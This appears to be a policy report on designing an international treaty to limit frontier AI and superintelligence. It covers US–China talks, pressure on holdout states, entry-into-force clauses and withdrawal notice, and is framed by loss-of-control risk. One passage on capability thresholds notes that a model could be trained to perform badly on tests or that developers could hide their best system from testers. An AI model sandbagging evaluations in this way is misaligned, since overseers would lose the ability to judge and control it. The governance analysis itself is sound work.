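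Others oppose a halt even if governments could arrange one, because it would delay medical and economic benefits and because the powers to track chips and question researchers could help a repressive government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse for freedom, because a company that built a superintelligence and could control it might leave between one and ten people with unmatched power. But they think developers are not on track to make a superintelligence controllable, so by their own account this outcome is less likely than losing control. Their reply also doesn't address the danger of abuse during the halt. A council of two makes that danger worse, because one of its members is a one-party state and would receive information about research in every other member country.

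Another objection is that countries should build defences against dangerous AI instead of halting its development. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would arrive in time for every threat, and give the example of biological weapons, which may be much cheaper to use than to defend against. Both sides are making forecasts. If defences did keep up with attacks, the argument for a strict cap would be considerably weaker, and a treaty with more members and lighter duties might be enough.

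The American government has raised a version of this objection. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Anyone who believes this will see a mutual halt as giving up a defence, however carefully the two sides verify it.

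### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi have discussed AI several times this year. Their first talks on guardrails ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, which say the dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The American statement schedules the next exchange before the end of November, and the Chinese one schedules it in November. The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports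 that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne reports that he counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. But Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

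The announced results include no limit on training, no inspections and no duty to tell the other side about a large project. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips also continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

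Scher and colleagues sketch how a full agreement might develop from small bilateral steps, though they offer this as a hypothetical, not a recommendation. In the first stage, the two leaders would rule out some uses of AI in a joint declaration. In the second, their officials would open secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of major training runs. The third stage would add limits on training. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, and the understanding about military decisions resembles part of the first. Still missing are the reports and advance notice, which would show each government what the other was building.

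The talks show that a club of two can make quick progress on measures that require little sacrifice from its members. The two governments went from an unproductive meeting to an agreed incident channel within the year, without needing anyone else's consent. The talks have not yet shown that two states can agree to give up computing power or a lead in AI. In the stag hunt described earlier, each side holds back only if it believes its own project would do it more harm than good, and Bessent's remarks suggest that the American government doesn't currently believe this.

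A larger negotiation would face the same obstacle, because it would still need both countries. The lack of progress on limits is therefore a reason to doubt that any strong treaty is close, but not a reason to prefer a wide treaty to a narrow one. Other governments might be able to help by offering to host inspections or by testing verification methods that the two rivals could later use.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they agreed to give each other notice of large training runs, that would be much better evidence that a club of two could work than another statement about military AI, because each government would have to reveal something it would prefer to keep secret.

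## What can members do about states that stay outside?

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention (United Nations, 1980), a treaty gives an outside state no obligations or rights without its consent. Article 35 adds that an obligation binds such a state only if the state accepts it expressly and in writing. A parallel 1986 convention on treaties with international organisations has almost the same rule. According to *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), the drafters of the 1986 convention hardly disputed the principle and argued mainly about its consequences and exceptions.

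Members can decide how they deal with outsiders. They can stop selling chips to a holdout or refuse visas to its researchers without its consent, although earlier trade agreements may restrict what they can do. The UN Charter generally forbids them to use force, even if a smaller treaty allows it.

The two-state draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would require little of most members in dealing with outsiders. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would not have to enforce the ban against them. They would only have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other members. A small country could therefore join without having to punish a powerful neighbour.

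### Refusing to sell chips

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would normally let members sell AI chips to each other but would set a presumption against any sale to an outsider. Its rules for chipmaking machines are stricter, and even a sale between members would depend on how likely the buyer was to divert the machines or leave the treaty. Members would also need permission to sell outsiders other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology. Phones and cars use chips like these, so a state that stayed outside could lose access to much more than AI.

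MIRI argues that no outsider could soon copy the chip supply chain if China, the United States and their close allies were all members. A holdout would keep its existing chips, but they would gradually wear out. It couldn't secretly rent members' chips, because inspectors would check what every large cluster was doing.

How well this works depends on how many chips a dangerous project needs. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. If a holdout runs its chips at half that speed, training takes this long:

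| Chips | 10²⁴ operations (the proposed cap) | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 23 days | 64 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 6 hours | 8 months |

Export controls can keep a holdout away from the frontier, but they probably can't hold it to the treaty's proposed cap. A holdout could exceed that cap within a month using only 1,000 H100s, which would have cost about $31 million in 2025. Export controls are unlikely to stop a determined government from getting that many, though they have a much better chance of stopping it from getting 100,000.

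The holdout's position could also improve with time. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a state that loses a fifth of its chips every year can still do the equivalent of 2.4 times as much training the following year. MIRI accepts that better methods could eventually cancel out the members' advantage, but expects that a state with few chips would need many years to get there.

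American chip controls on China are the best test so far of denying a state computing power, and the results are mixed. China has far less computing power than the United States, despite smuggling and Huawei's own chips, but its models are only months behind. Denying chips to a smaller holdout should work better, because it would have less money for smuggled chips and no domestic chipmaker like Huawei. But China would have to help, since otherwise Huawei would be the obvious alternative supplier.

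Governments are already forming groups without China to protect the AI supply chain. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to China-related risks, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). A group like this could be good at keeping chips from a holdout, but its purpose is to guard against China, one of the two states an AI treaty most needs.

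Members could also try to deny holdouts expertise. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Their draft would bar members' citizens from funding, teaching or assisting banned research anywhere. MIRI suggests that researchers who move abroad to evade the ban should risk arrest, and that members should pay for former AI developers to move into safer work. The second idea has a precedent in an international centre set up in 1994, which gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills.

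### Taxing outsiders' trade

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) makes the best-known case for penalties. In its model, club members charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Small trade penalties make a large coalition stable in the model, while the only coalitions that are stable without them do very little to cut emissions. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions applied the same idea to a much narrower range of goods.

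The tariff works only if joining isn't too costly. *A Climate Club Approach to International Agreements* (2015) quotes Nordhaus's finding that a fairly low tariff brings high participation if the target carbon price is at most $50 a ton. IIASA's *A new model for climate treaties* (2014) reports that in results Nordhaus presented that year, most of the world's regions joined at $25 or $50 a ton, but participation at $75 to $100 never exceeded about half that level.

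A rough formula shows why. If exporters bear the whole tariff, a state gains by joining when

t × E × m > c

Here t is the tariff, E is the state's exports as a share of its income, m is the share of those exports sold to members, and c is the cost of joining as a share of income. Suppose exports are 20% of income, half of them go to members, and joining costs 0.5% of income. A 5% tariff is then enough. If all the exports go to members, 2.5% is enough, so each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest. A club that starts with the biggest markets might keep growing without raising its tariff.

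For most states, a cap on AI training would cost little today, so a modest tariff might persuade them to join. If a state expected advanced AI to add 5% to its income and sent half its exports to members, they would need a 50% tariff to persuade it. Few governments would impose that on a major trading partner, which would probably retaliate. A tariff on all goods might also break World Trade Organization rules unless governments agreed on an exception.

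MIRI suggests a narrower penalty, a ban on imports of AI services developed in non-member countries. This would protect companies in member states, which might otherwise lobby against the treaty, from foreign rivals that save money by skipping safety work. But it would not deter a government that wanted advanced AI for its army.

### Publishing a list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has only about 40 members, but it has got more than 200 countries and territories to commit to its standards, mostly through regional partner bodies. The G7 governments founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. Assessors examine each country's laws and how well they work in practice. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan, and puts the worst cases on a "black list".

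FATF cannot fine a country, but its lists matter because banks treat business with listed countries as risky and ask more questions, charge more or turn customers away. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Many countries have changed their laws to get off the list.

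The method works badly on governments that can live without foreign banks. North Korea and Iran have been on the blacklist most of the time since about 2010. It also works badly on powerful countries. A 2016 review gave the United States the lowest possible grade for identifying who really owns companies, but FATF didn't grey-list it. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 and then turned down Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

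In 2023 Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for civilian AI. A new international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies or projects, so each government would have to oversee its own developers. Countries could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips. A country might have to impose both bans to be certified itself, which would spread the pressure beyond the founding members.

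Certification would be a good way to reach the many countries that could host a data centre but have no strong wish to build dangerous AI, since they might tighten their rules simply to keep their customers. It would be less useful against a secret project, because a government training a model in its own data centre needn't leave any record with an outside company, the way a suspicious payment leaves one with a bank. The proposal also leaves out military AI, and customs officers might struggle to enforce the import ban once most products involved AI somewhere in their supply chains.

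In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former chair of FATF's Risk Group, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as unusual growth in computing use or AI systems doing much more AI research by themselves. Both would slow or pause specified work when the signs appeared. Perfect verification is impossible, so the aim would be to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". A certifying body could look for the same signs in countries outside the pact.

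### Offering something in return

Members can also make joining more attractive. MIRI proposes giving new members access to the coalition's computing clusters for useful applications, and having richer members help poorer ones with technical support and money. The founders would pay for much of the early monitoring, when it is most expensive.

Access to computing clusters is a better offer than chips, because members can cut it off if a state leaves the treaty. They can't easily get back chips they have shipped or a model somebody has downloaded. But access attracts outsiders only if they don't already have it, and today almost anyone can pay to use a leading model or download a good Chinese one for free. Members would first have to take some of this access away from outsiders, who might well see the offer as a threat.

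Some states might care more about security. South Korea gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, which it relied on for protection. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A government offered similar assurances over AI would have reason to question whether they would be kept.

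Rewards can also encourage the behaviour that members want to stop. If a state gets a large payment for closing a dangerous AI project, others may start projects so that they will be paid to close them. Giving the same benefits to states that never had such a project would weaken this incentive, though it would cost more.

### Going through the Security Council

The UN Security Council can impose duties on states that haven't joined a treaty. This is consistent with the consent rule, because states that join the UN promise to carry out the Council's decisions. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members.

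The closest model for AI is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in 2004. It requires every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to control related materials and exports. A similar resolution on AI could require every government to register large chip clusters and punish private developers who exceeded a training limit. It would apply to countries that might take decades to ratify a treaty.

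Resolution 1540 set no penalties, and many countries were slow to pass the laws it required. It also does not restrict governments' own weapons programmes, which is probably one reason no permanent member vetoed it. A resolution that limited governments' AI projects would be much harder to pass. The United States, China and Russia would all have to accept it. Russia has little frontier AI to give up but might want something in return for its vote.

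The Council can also punish a particular state. It imposed sanctions on North Korea after the 2006 nuclear test, even though North Korea had already announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme. A permanent member can weaken enforcement years after the Council has agreed on it, as Russia did in 2024 when it vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions.

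AI treaty members can't escape the UN Security Council's veto by creating their own council without vetoes and letting it authorise force. *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament* (Koplow, 2016) considers the same idea for nuclear disarmament and explains that it fails because, under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter override those under any other treaty.

### Threatening force

Both draft treaties would nevertheless allow military action. *Article XII* of the draft on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls this "Protective Actions". A member could act if it had credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the treaty, was developing superintelligence or was about to. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It could then sabotage the project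 with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its data centres.

Members couldn't use the article as an excuse to take territory or change a government, and they would have to limit harm to civilians. The attacker would publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the treaty's council would review the action afterwards.

The power is still very broad. Both drafts assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Read literally, this could make a non-member a target for training a model on the scale of gpt-oss-120B, which took about five times the compute allowed. Any action would still have to be necessary and proportionate. In the two-state version, the council decides by consensus, so it probably couldn't condemn an American or Chinese strike unless the attacker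 agreed.

The drafts justify such strikes as self-defence, on the grounds that superintelligence could threaten everyone too quickly for states to wait. This is difficult to argue under existing law, because the UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend this only to imminent attacks. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Members could promise each other not to treat a strike as aggression, but their promise wouldn't bind the target or its allies.

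Past attacks on nuclear programmes have delayed them more reliably than they have ended them. In 2010 the cyberweapon Stuxnet, reportedly American and Israeli, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in 2026, and Iran's parliament has since debated leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Delaying an AI project could be more valuable than delaying a nuclear one if researchers used the time to make AI safer. But an attack could also push the target to hide its next project.

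The greatest danger is that a strike starts a war between nuclear powers. Let p be the chance that the holdout's project would cause a global catastrophe, s the chance that a strike prevents it, w the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war, and L how bad that war would be compared with the AI catastrophe. A strike then does more good than harm if

s × p > w × L

Suppose that a strike has a 50% chance of success and that the resulting war would be a fifth as bad as an AI catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe without a strike is 2%, a strike is worth it only if the risk of war is below 5%. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the limit is 50%. If it is 90%, the strike is worth it even if war is certain. People who disagree about strikes may therefore mostly disagree about how dangerous AI is. This calculation also leaves out serious costs, including the chance that the intelligence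 behind the strike is wrong and the example the attack sets for other governments.

*Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy* argues that threatening military strikes wouldn't work. In its example, China tells the United States to ban AI research within six months or face airstrikes on data centres in Silicon Valley. The paper puts the chance of compliance at less than 1%, because American leaders would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums.

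*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a government that understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence. If one leader didn't understand, an alliance of frightened great powers could still make clear that they would stop the project. The page accepts that this could lead to military action, or even to war if the holdout chose to escalate, but argues that preventing human extinction would justify it.

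Yudkowsky goes further in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, arguing that force should be predictable and avoidable, like the force behind an ordinary law. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre, he argues, the great powers should first ask it to shut the site down and, if it refused, destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would answer with nuclear weapons, because it wouldn't survive the response. He considers unclear warnings more dangerous, and suggests that misread diplomatic messages contributed to Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

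This answers part of the objection. In the critic's example, one rival issues the ultimatum alone. A joint warning from the United States and China to a much weaker state would be far more believable, and that state would have a better reason to comply because the two powers would be accepting the same limits. But the argument depends on the great powers sharing the fear. If they don't, the drafts' threats might give one of them a legal excuse to attack a country it already disliked.

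### Can these tools replace wide membership?

In the earlier example of five states with independent risks, a treaty between A and B leaves a 7.8% risk of catastrophe, all of it from the three outsiders. If denial and penalties halved each outsider's risk, the total would fall to about 4%. If the three joined and each one's risk fell to a tenth of its original level, the total would be 0.8%. Pressure on outsiders can therefore make a small club safer, but having them join and accept inspections would reduce the risk further.

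MIRI points out that members have to pay to monitor even harmless states outside the treaty, which may deter small countries from joining. Members would also trust each other less, because any of them could secretly move research to a country that inspectors can't visit. The drafts encourage members to help detect dangerous work in outside countries, but don't require it.

These tools also depend on which states join. Chip denial requires the states that supply the chip industry, tariffs require members with large markets, and certification requires enough importing countries to make exclusion painful. A pact between only the United States and China could still use force and apply a lot of economic pressure.

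### When the outsider is the United States or China

None of these tools is likely to force either leading power to join. If the United States stayed out, its allies would have to stop supplying chips and equipment to the country that defends them, and American companies design most of the chips. If China stayed out, members would rely on the controls that have had mixed results so far. Either country could veto a Security Council resolution.

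Tariffs would hurt the United States or China, but probably not enough to make either join. Exports are roughly 11% of GDP for the United States and about 20% for China. By the formula above, a 10% tariff from every trading partner would cost the United States about 1.1% of its income and China about 2%. A government that expected AI to bring it much faster growth or military superiority would probably accept that loss.

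Sabotage or a strike would risk nuclear war. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China would probably notice a growing American lead in time to respond if the lead took months or years to develop. Attacking American data centres would still be dangerous. IAPS also argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. If so, each power has less to gain from racing and somewhat less reason to attack the other for racing.

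Suppose A in the five-state example stays outside and pressure lowers its risk by only a tenth. Even if everyone else joins, the remaining risk is 18%, compared with 20% without the pressure. Members would reduce the risk much more by finding terms that A would accept.

Members might have more power over a leading state that joined and later wanted to leave. Both drafts require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. The state would have agreed to this as a member, so the rule on consent is less of an obstacle, but it could still refuse to comply. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China install switches that could permanently shut down each other's clusters. These would work without the departing state's cooperation, but each country would have to trust that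 the other couldn't remove them, and that nobody would set them off by mistake or in an unrelated crisis.

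## How could the entry-into-force clause of an AI treaty be written?

Members of a treaty to limit AI have few good ways to restrain a frontier state that stays outside, so the treaty needs such states to have joined by the time it takes effect. Drafters can make this a condition in the entry-into-force clause. Governments have already signed two international agreements on AI, but for purposes other than limiting it.

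### The two AI agreements so far

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI governance, though it isn't in force yet. Under the text from the Council of Europe (2024), it takes effect three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states. In late October 2026 it had 21 signatories but only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU counts towards the five but not towards the three member states. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, member states with fewer than 600,000 inhabitants between them, have all signed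 and could bring the convention into force by ratifying it.

A low threshold suits this convention, as it suited the one against slavery, because each party's compliance helps its own people. But the convention would do little about frontier AI. It leaves out national defence, lets parties exempt work that protects their national security, and mostly doesn't apply to research on systems that developers haven't yet released. The United States has signed, but China took no part in the drafting, so it could join only after the convention takes effect, and only if every party, however small, agreed to invite it.

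The other agreement sets up the World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists eight more that joined soon afterwards. Yicai's news report *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) counts 38 founding members. China was the first to ratify. Its legislature voted to do so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

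The United States isn't a member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the founders are going ahead without it. The organisation's priorities are training, joint research and access to AI for developing countries, and they include no limits on frontier development. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that at a UN meeting the week before, the American government argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while the Chinese government presented China's cheap, open models as a public good. Of the 37 members that SESEC lists, only Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe's convention.

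### Five clauses tried on five states

A treaty to limit frontier AI would need a different clause. The five-state example, with independent risks, shows how much the wording matters. Suppose A has 60% of the five states' computing power, B has 20%, C 10%, D 6% and E 4%. The table assumes that the treaty starts with the least dangerous group of members that meets its condition.

| What the clause requires | Members that are enough | Risk left | States that can each block it |
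|---|---|---|---|
| Any three states | C, D and E | 32% | None |
| 55% of computing power | A | 21.7% | A |
| A and B, by name | A and B | 7.8% | A and B |
| 90% of computing power | A, B and C, or A, B, D and E | 3% or 5% | A and B |
| All five states | All five | 0% | All five |

With no treaty, the risk is 37.3%, so a clause that any three states can satisfy may achieve very little.

Under the 55% clause, the treaty could enter into force with only one member. Kyoto and Paris avoided this by also requiring a minimum number of ratifications. If the AI clause required 55% of computing power and three states, A, D and E would be enough, and the remaining risk would still be about 19% because B could stay out. The 55% threshold brought many countries into Paris because no country produced close to half of the world's emissions. Where one state has more than half of the total, the threshold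 in effect just requires that state to join.

Raising the required share to 90% gives A and B a veto each, as naming them does, and also requires either C or the two smallest states to join. Requiring all five states would remove the last few points of risk, but E, which poses 1% of risk, could then keep the whole 37.3% in place by refusing to join.

A strict clause may also never be met. Suppose A and B are each 70% likely to ratify, the other three are each 90% likely, and their decisions don't depend on each other or on the clause. The average risk is then 11% if any three states are enough, 19% if the clause names A and B, and 24% if it requires all five. The loosest clause gives the lowest risk here because the clause doesn't affect who ratifies, so a stricter one can only stop willing states from starting.

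A strict clause is therefore worth having only if it makes A and B more likely to ratify by removing each one's fear of holding back alone. On these numbers, naming them in the clause is better if that fear would otherwise reduce each one's chance of ratifying from 70% to less than about 45%. Rivals in a stag hunt could easily be that afraid, but governments that already trusted each other's intentions probably wouldn't be, and the strict clause would then mostly add delay.

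### Counting chips, training runs or capability

If the clause uses a share, drafters have to decide what to count. The World AI Cooperation Organization's members have about two-fifths of the world's people, so they would have great weight if the clause counted population. If it counted computing power, nearly all of their weight would come from China.

Chips are the easiest to count, since they are physical objects and companies keep records of sales. But drafters have to choose whether to count them by location or by owner. Suppose A's companies keep a quarter of their chips in D. If the clause counts by owner, A has 60% of the total and can keep the others from reaching a 55% threshold. If it counts by location, A has 45% and the other four have the required 55%, so the treaty could enter into force without A.

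States could also exploit small errors. In the table, C can't block the 90% clause because the other four have exactly 90%. If C declared even one chip too many, their share would fall just below 90% and C would have a veto. D would have to overstate its chips by about three-quarters to get a veto. Either state could also get one honestly by buying more chips, so the clause might encourage the build-up the treaty is supposed to prevent. CFC producers seem to have raised their output for a similar reason before the Montreal Protocol.

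Drafters could reduce this problem by counting the chips each state had before the talks began, and by choosing a percentage that no state could cross with a small change. A state that wanted to hide a project would instead have reason to declare fewer chips than it had, to attract less attention. Inspectors would therefore have to look for errors in both directions.

Training runs are closer to what a treaty would limit, but developers often keep the details secret, and a state could gain weight by finishing several large runs before the cut-off date. The measure would also become outdated quickly. If methods keep improving threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now will achieve what takes 27 times as many today. Finke similarly argues that limits on training wouldn't stop progress completely, because developers would keep improving their data and methods.

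Capability is the measure closest to the danger. Finke suggests that an agreement could restrict systems that can copy themselves without help, do a large share of today's intellectual work, or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. But nobody has yet defined such levels in a way that would withstand developers' attempts to evade them. A developer could train a system to do badly on the test, or not show testers its best one. Capability also can't be added up across states. Ten countries with weak models don't amount to one country with a strong one, so a threshold like "55% of the world's AI capability" doesn't mean much.

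For these reasons, the measures may be more useful for choosing which states to name than for calculating a percentage. The clause could list every state that has more than a tenth of the world's AI chips and a developer within a year of the best known model. Today that list would probably be the United States and China. A published test might also make it easier for governments to accept being listed, which the Indian government found difficult with the nuclear test ban. But the test would have to be strict, because the reactor test for the nuclear treaty produced 44 names when negotiators mainly cared about eight.

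### Who does the counting?

Earlier treaties could rely on figures from existing bodies, such as the UN Environment Programme and the International Maritime Organization. No established body has comparable figures for AI chips and is trusted by both the United States and China. The treaty could create an agency to compile the figures, but that agency wouldn't normally exist until the treaty was in force, so it couldn't determine whether the conditions for entry into force had been met.

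Negotiators could agree on the figures and attach them to the treaty. Kyoto's negotiators did this with a table of 1990 emissions, so anyone could work out how close the protocol was to entering into force. This would prevent arguments about the arithmetic, but the figures for AI would soon be out of date. Alternatively, the signatories could set up a preparatory commission immediately, as the signatories of the nuclear test ban did, and have it count chips while governments were still ratifying.

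Someone also has to keep the list or the figures current. Under the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the agency could change technical definitions if a majority of the council agreed. For an amendment, a third of the parties would have to support considering it, and every party would have to accept it. If the council recommended the amendment, it would pass unless a party objected within 90 days. The parties would also review the whole treaty every three years.

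Majority votes would suit changes to the definitions used to measure chips, since chip performance improves every year. But these procedures apply only after entry into force, and an outdated list of required states causes harm before then. Drafters could let the states that had already ratified revise the list once a year until the treaty took effect. Those states might be tempted to drop a difficult state that was still dangerous, so the treaty should require every listed state that had ratified to agree to any change.

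The choice of depositary matters too, because the depositary announces that the condition has been met. Kazakov (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, reports that Russia's government accepted the Shanghai agreement in November and told its foreign ministry to notify China's government. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to give the other that role in a treaty that limited its own companies. The 1963 test ban had three depositaries, in Washington, London and Moscow, so East Germany could join through Moscow even though the United States didn't recognise it as a state. Two depositaries could work for an AI treaty if it also specified what happens when they disagree.

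### Starting some duties before others

A treaty's duties can take effect in stages. A duty to report large chip clusters could begin when any two states had ratified, inspections could begin when countries A and B had ratified, and limits on training could begin after inspectors had checked both countries' declared sites. The strictest duty would then begin only after there was some evidence that the main members were able and willing to comply with it.

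These stages should all be in one treaty rather than in separate protocols to a framework convention, so that each government has to seek approval at home only once. This makes the first vote harder to win, but a new parliament then can't delay the limits on training after rival states have opened their sites to inspectors.

States can also act sooner by applying a treaty provisionally, before it formally binds them. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, it promised to apply the convention at once instead of waiting the usual 30 days. International inspectors arrived on 1 October, two weeks before the convention formally bound Syria. States could start reporting their chips and admitting inspectors while their legislatures debated an AI treaty. Accepting these duties early is fairly safe, but provisional limits on training are much riskier, because a leading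 state would be holding back before its rival had promised anything.

Some governments would be wary even of the safer duties. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and never ratified it, but the treaty applied provisionally to signatories. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. An AI treaty should specify which articles apply early and how a state can stop applying them.

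### Letting each state choose whom to wait for

The waiver in the Treaty of Tlatelolco let each Latin American state decide whether to wait for everyone else before being bound. An AI treaty could give states a finer choice by letting each one list, when it ratifies, the other states that must join before the limits apply to it.

Suppose state A will be bound only if B is, B only if A and C are, C only if A is, and E only if A and B are, while D sets no conditions. The depositary starts with every state that has ratified, crosses out any whose conditions aren't met by the states still on the list, and repeats this until no more drop out. If all five ratify, the limits bind all five. The depositary has to start from the full list because, if it started from an empty one and added states as their conditions were met, A and B would wait for each other forever.

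If C doesn't ratify, the depositary crosses out B, which had made C's participation a condition of joining. A then drops out because B has gone, and E follows. Only D is left, and the risk is 36%. If B had required only A's participation, the treaty would have started with everyone except C, and the risk would have been 5%. One demanding condition from a leading state can therefore be as harmful as a bad clause in the treaty.

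This method would at least show which states were waiting for which others. A government could still take credit for ratifying while listing a state it knew would never join. To prevent that, the treaty could limit each government's choices to a short list of frontier states.

### Setting a deadline

An AI treaty could let the states that had ratified it bring it into force without the remaining required states after a fixed time, which the nuclear test ban treaty doesn't allow. If the treaty required all five states to ratify and only E refused, the other four could bring it into force after a year, leaving a 1% risk.

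Even a year might be too long to wait for E. In the earlier example of a fast pact and a slow universal treaty, the two leading states posed a 4% risk in each year without limits. At that rate, waiting a year would add about four times as much risk as leaving E out altogether.

If everyone knew about the deadline, E could no longer demand much for its signature. But A might let the deadline pass on purpose, hoping that the others would restrain themselves while it stayed out. Each state should therefore decide for itself whether to go ahead, rather than be bound by a majority vote. B may have ratified only because it expected A to join, and if a vote held B to the limits without A, other governments would be afraid to ratify the next treaty.

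### States that get close to the frontier

Some countries that pose little danger when they join will become more dangerous later. The treaty could give them light duties at first, with heavier ones taking effect automatically once they had more than a certain number of chips or a developer there had trained a system above a certain level. Under a similar International Atomic Energy Agency rule, countries with very little nuclear material can suspend most of their inspection duties until they exceed set amounts.

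A treaty can't impose this on outsiders, so members should try to bring in countries such as C and D early, when promising to accept inspectors in the future seems to be almost no burden to them. Governments could try to stay just below the threshold, perhaps by placing their next data centre in a neighbouring country, so the count should include chips that a state's companies own abroad.

If a state outside the treaty nears the frontier, members may want to suspend their own limits. Suppose A and B are the only members, and C's risk rises from 5% to 15% as it catches up. Assuming the risks are independent, if A and B suspended their limits and went back to building as before, the total risk would rise from 17.5% to 44%.

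Removing the limit could still make sense if a member that finished a safe system first could protect everyone from C's system, or if the prospect of a race persuaded C to join. Otherwise, raising the limit by one step, under inspection, would be better than removing it. The treaty would also need a neutral judge of how close C was to the line, because a member tired of the limits could exaggerate C's progress. Such a member could also secretly sell C the chips it needed to reach the line.

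### How much notice should a leaving member give?

The Council of Europe's AI convention lets a party leave three to four months after giving notice. Both draft treaties on superintelligence require 12 months' notice. Finke recommends four months, based on a scenario in which an outsider that was far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction so far took about four months. Four months is therefore the longest notice period that would let a member leave by the time the outsider is ready to train, if the member gives notice when construction starts.

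With 12 months' notice, a member could be unable to respond for eight months after the outsider's data centre opened. But the right period depends on how early members can see the outsider coming and how quickly they can restart their own work:

longest safe notice = warning before construction + construction time − time to restart

With no early warning and two months to restart, members could allow only two months, so even four is too long. If they tracked chip sales well enough to get eight months' warning, they could allow ten. Finke accepts that good chip monitoring would change the answer, and so would faster construction.

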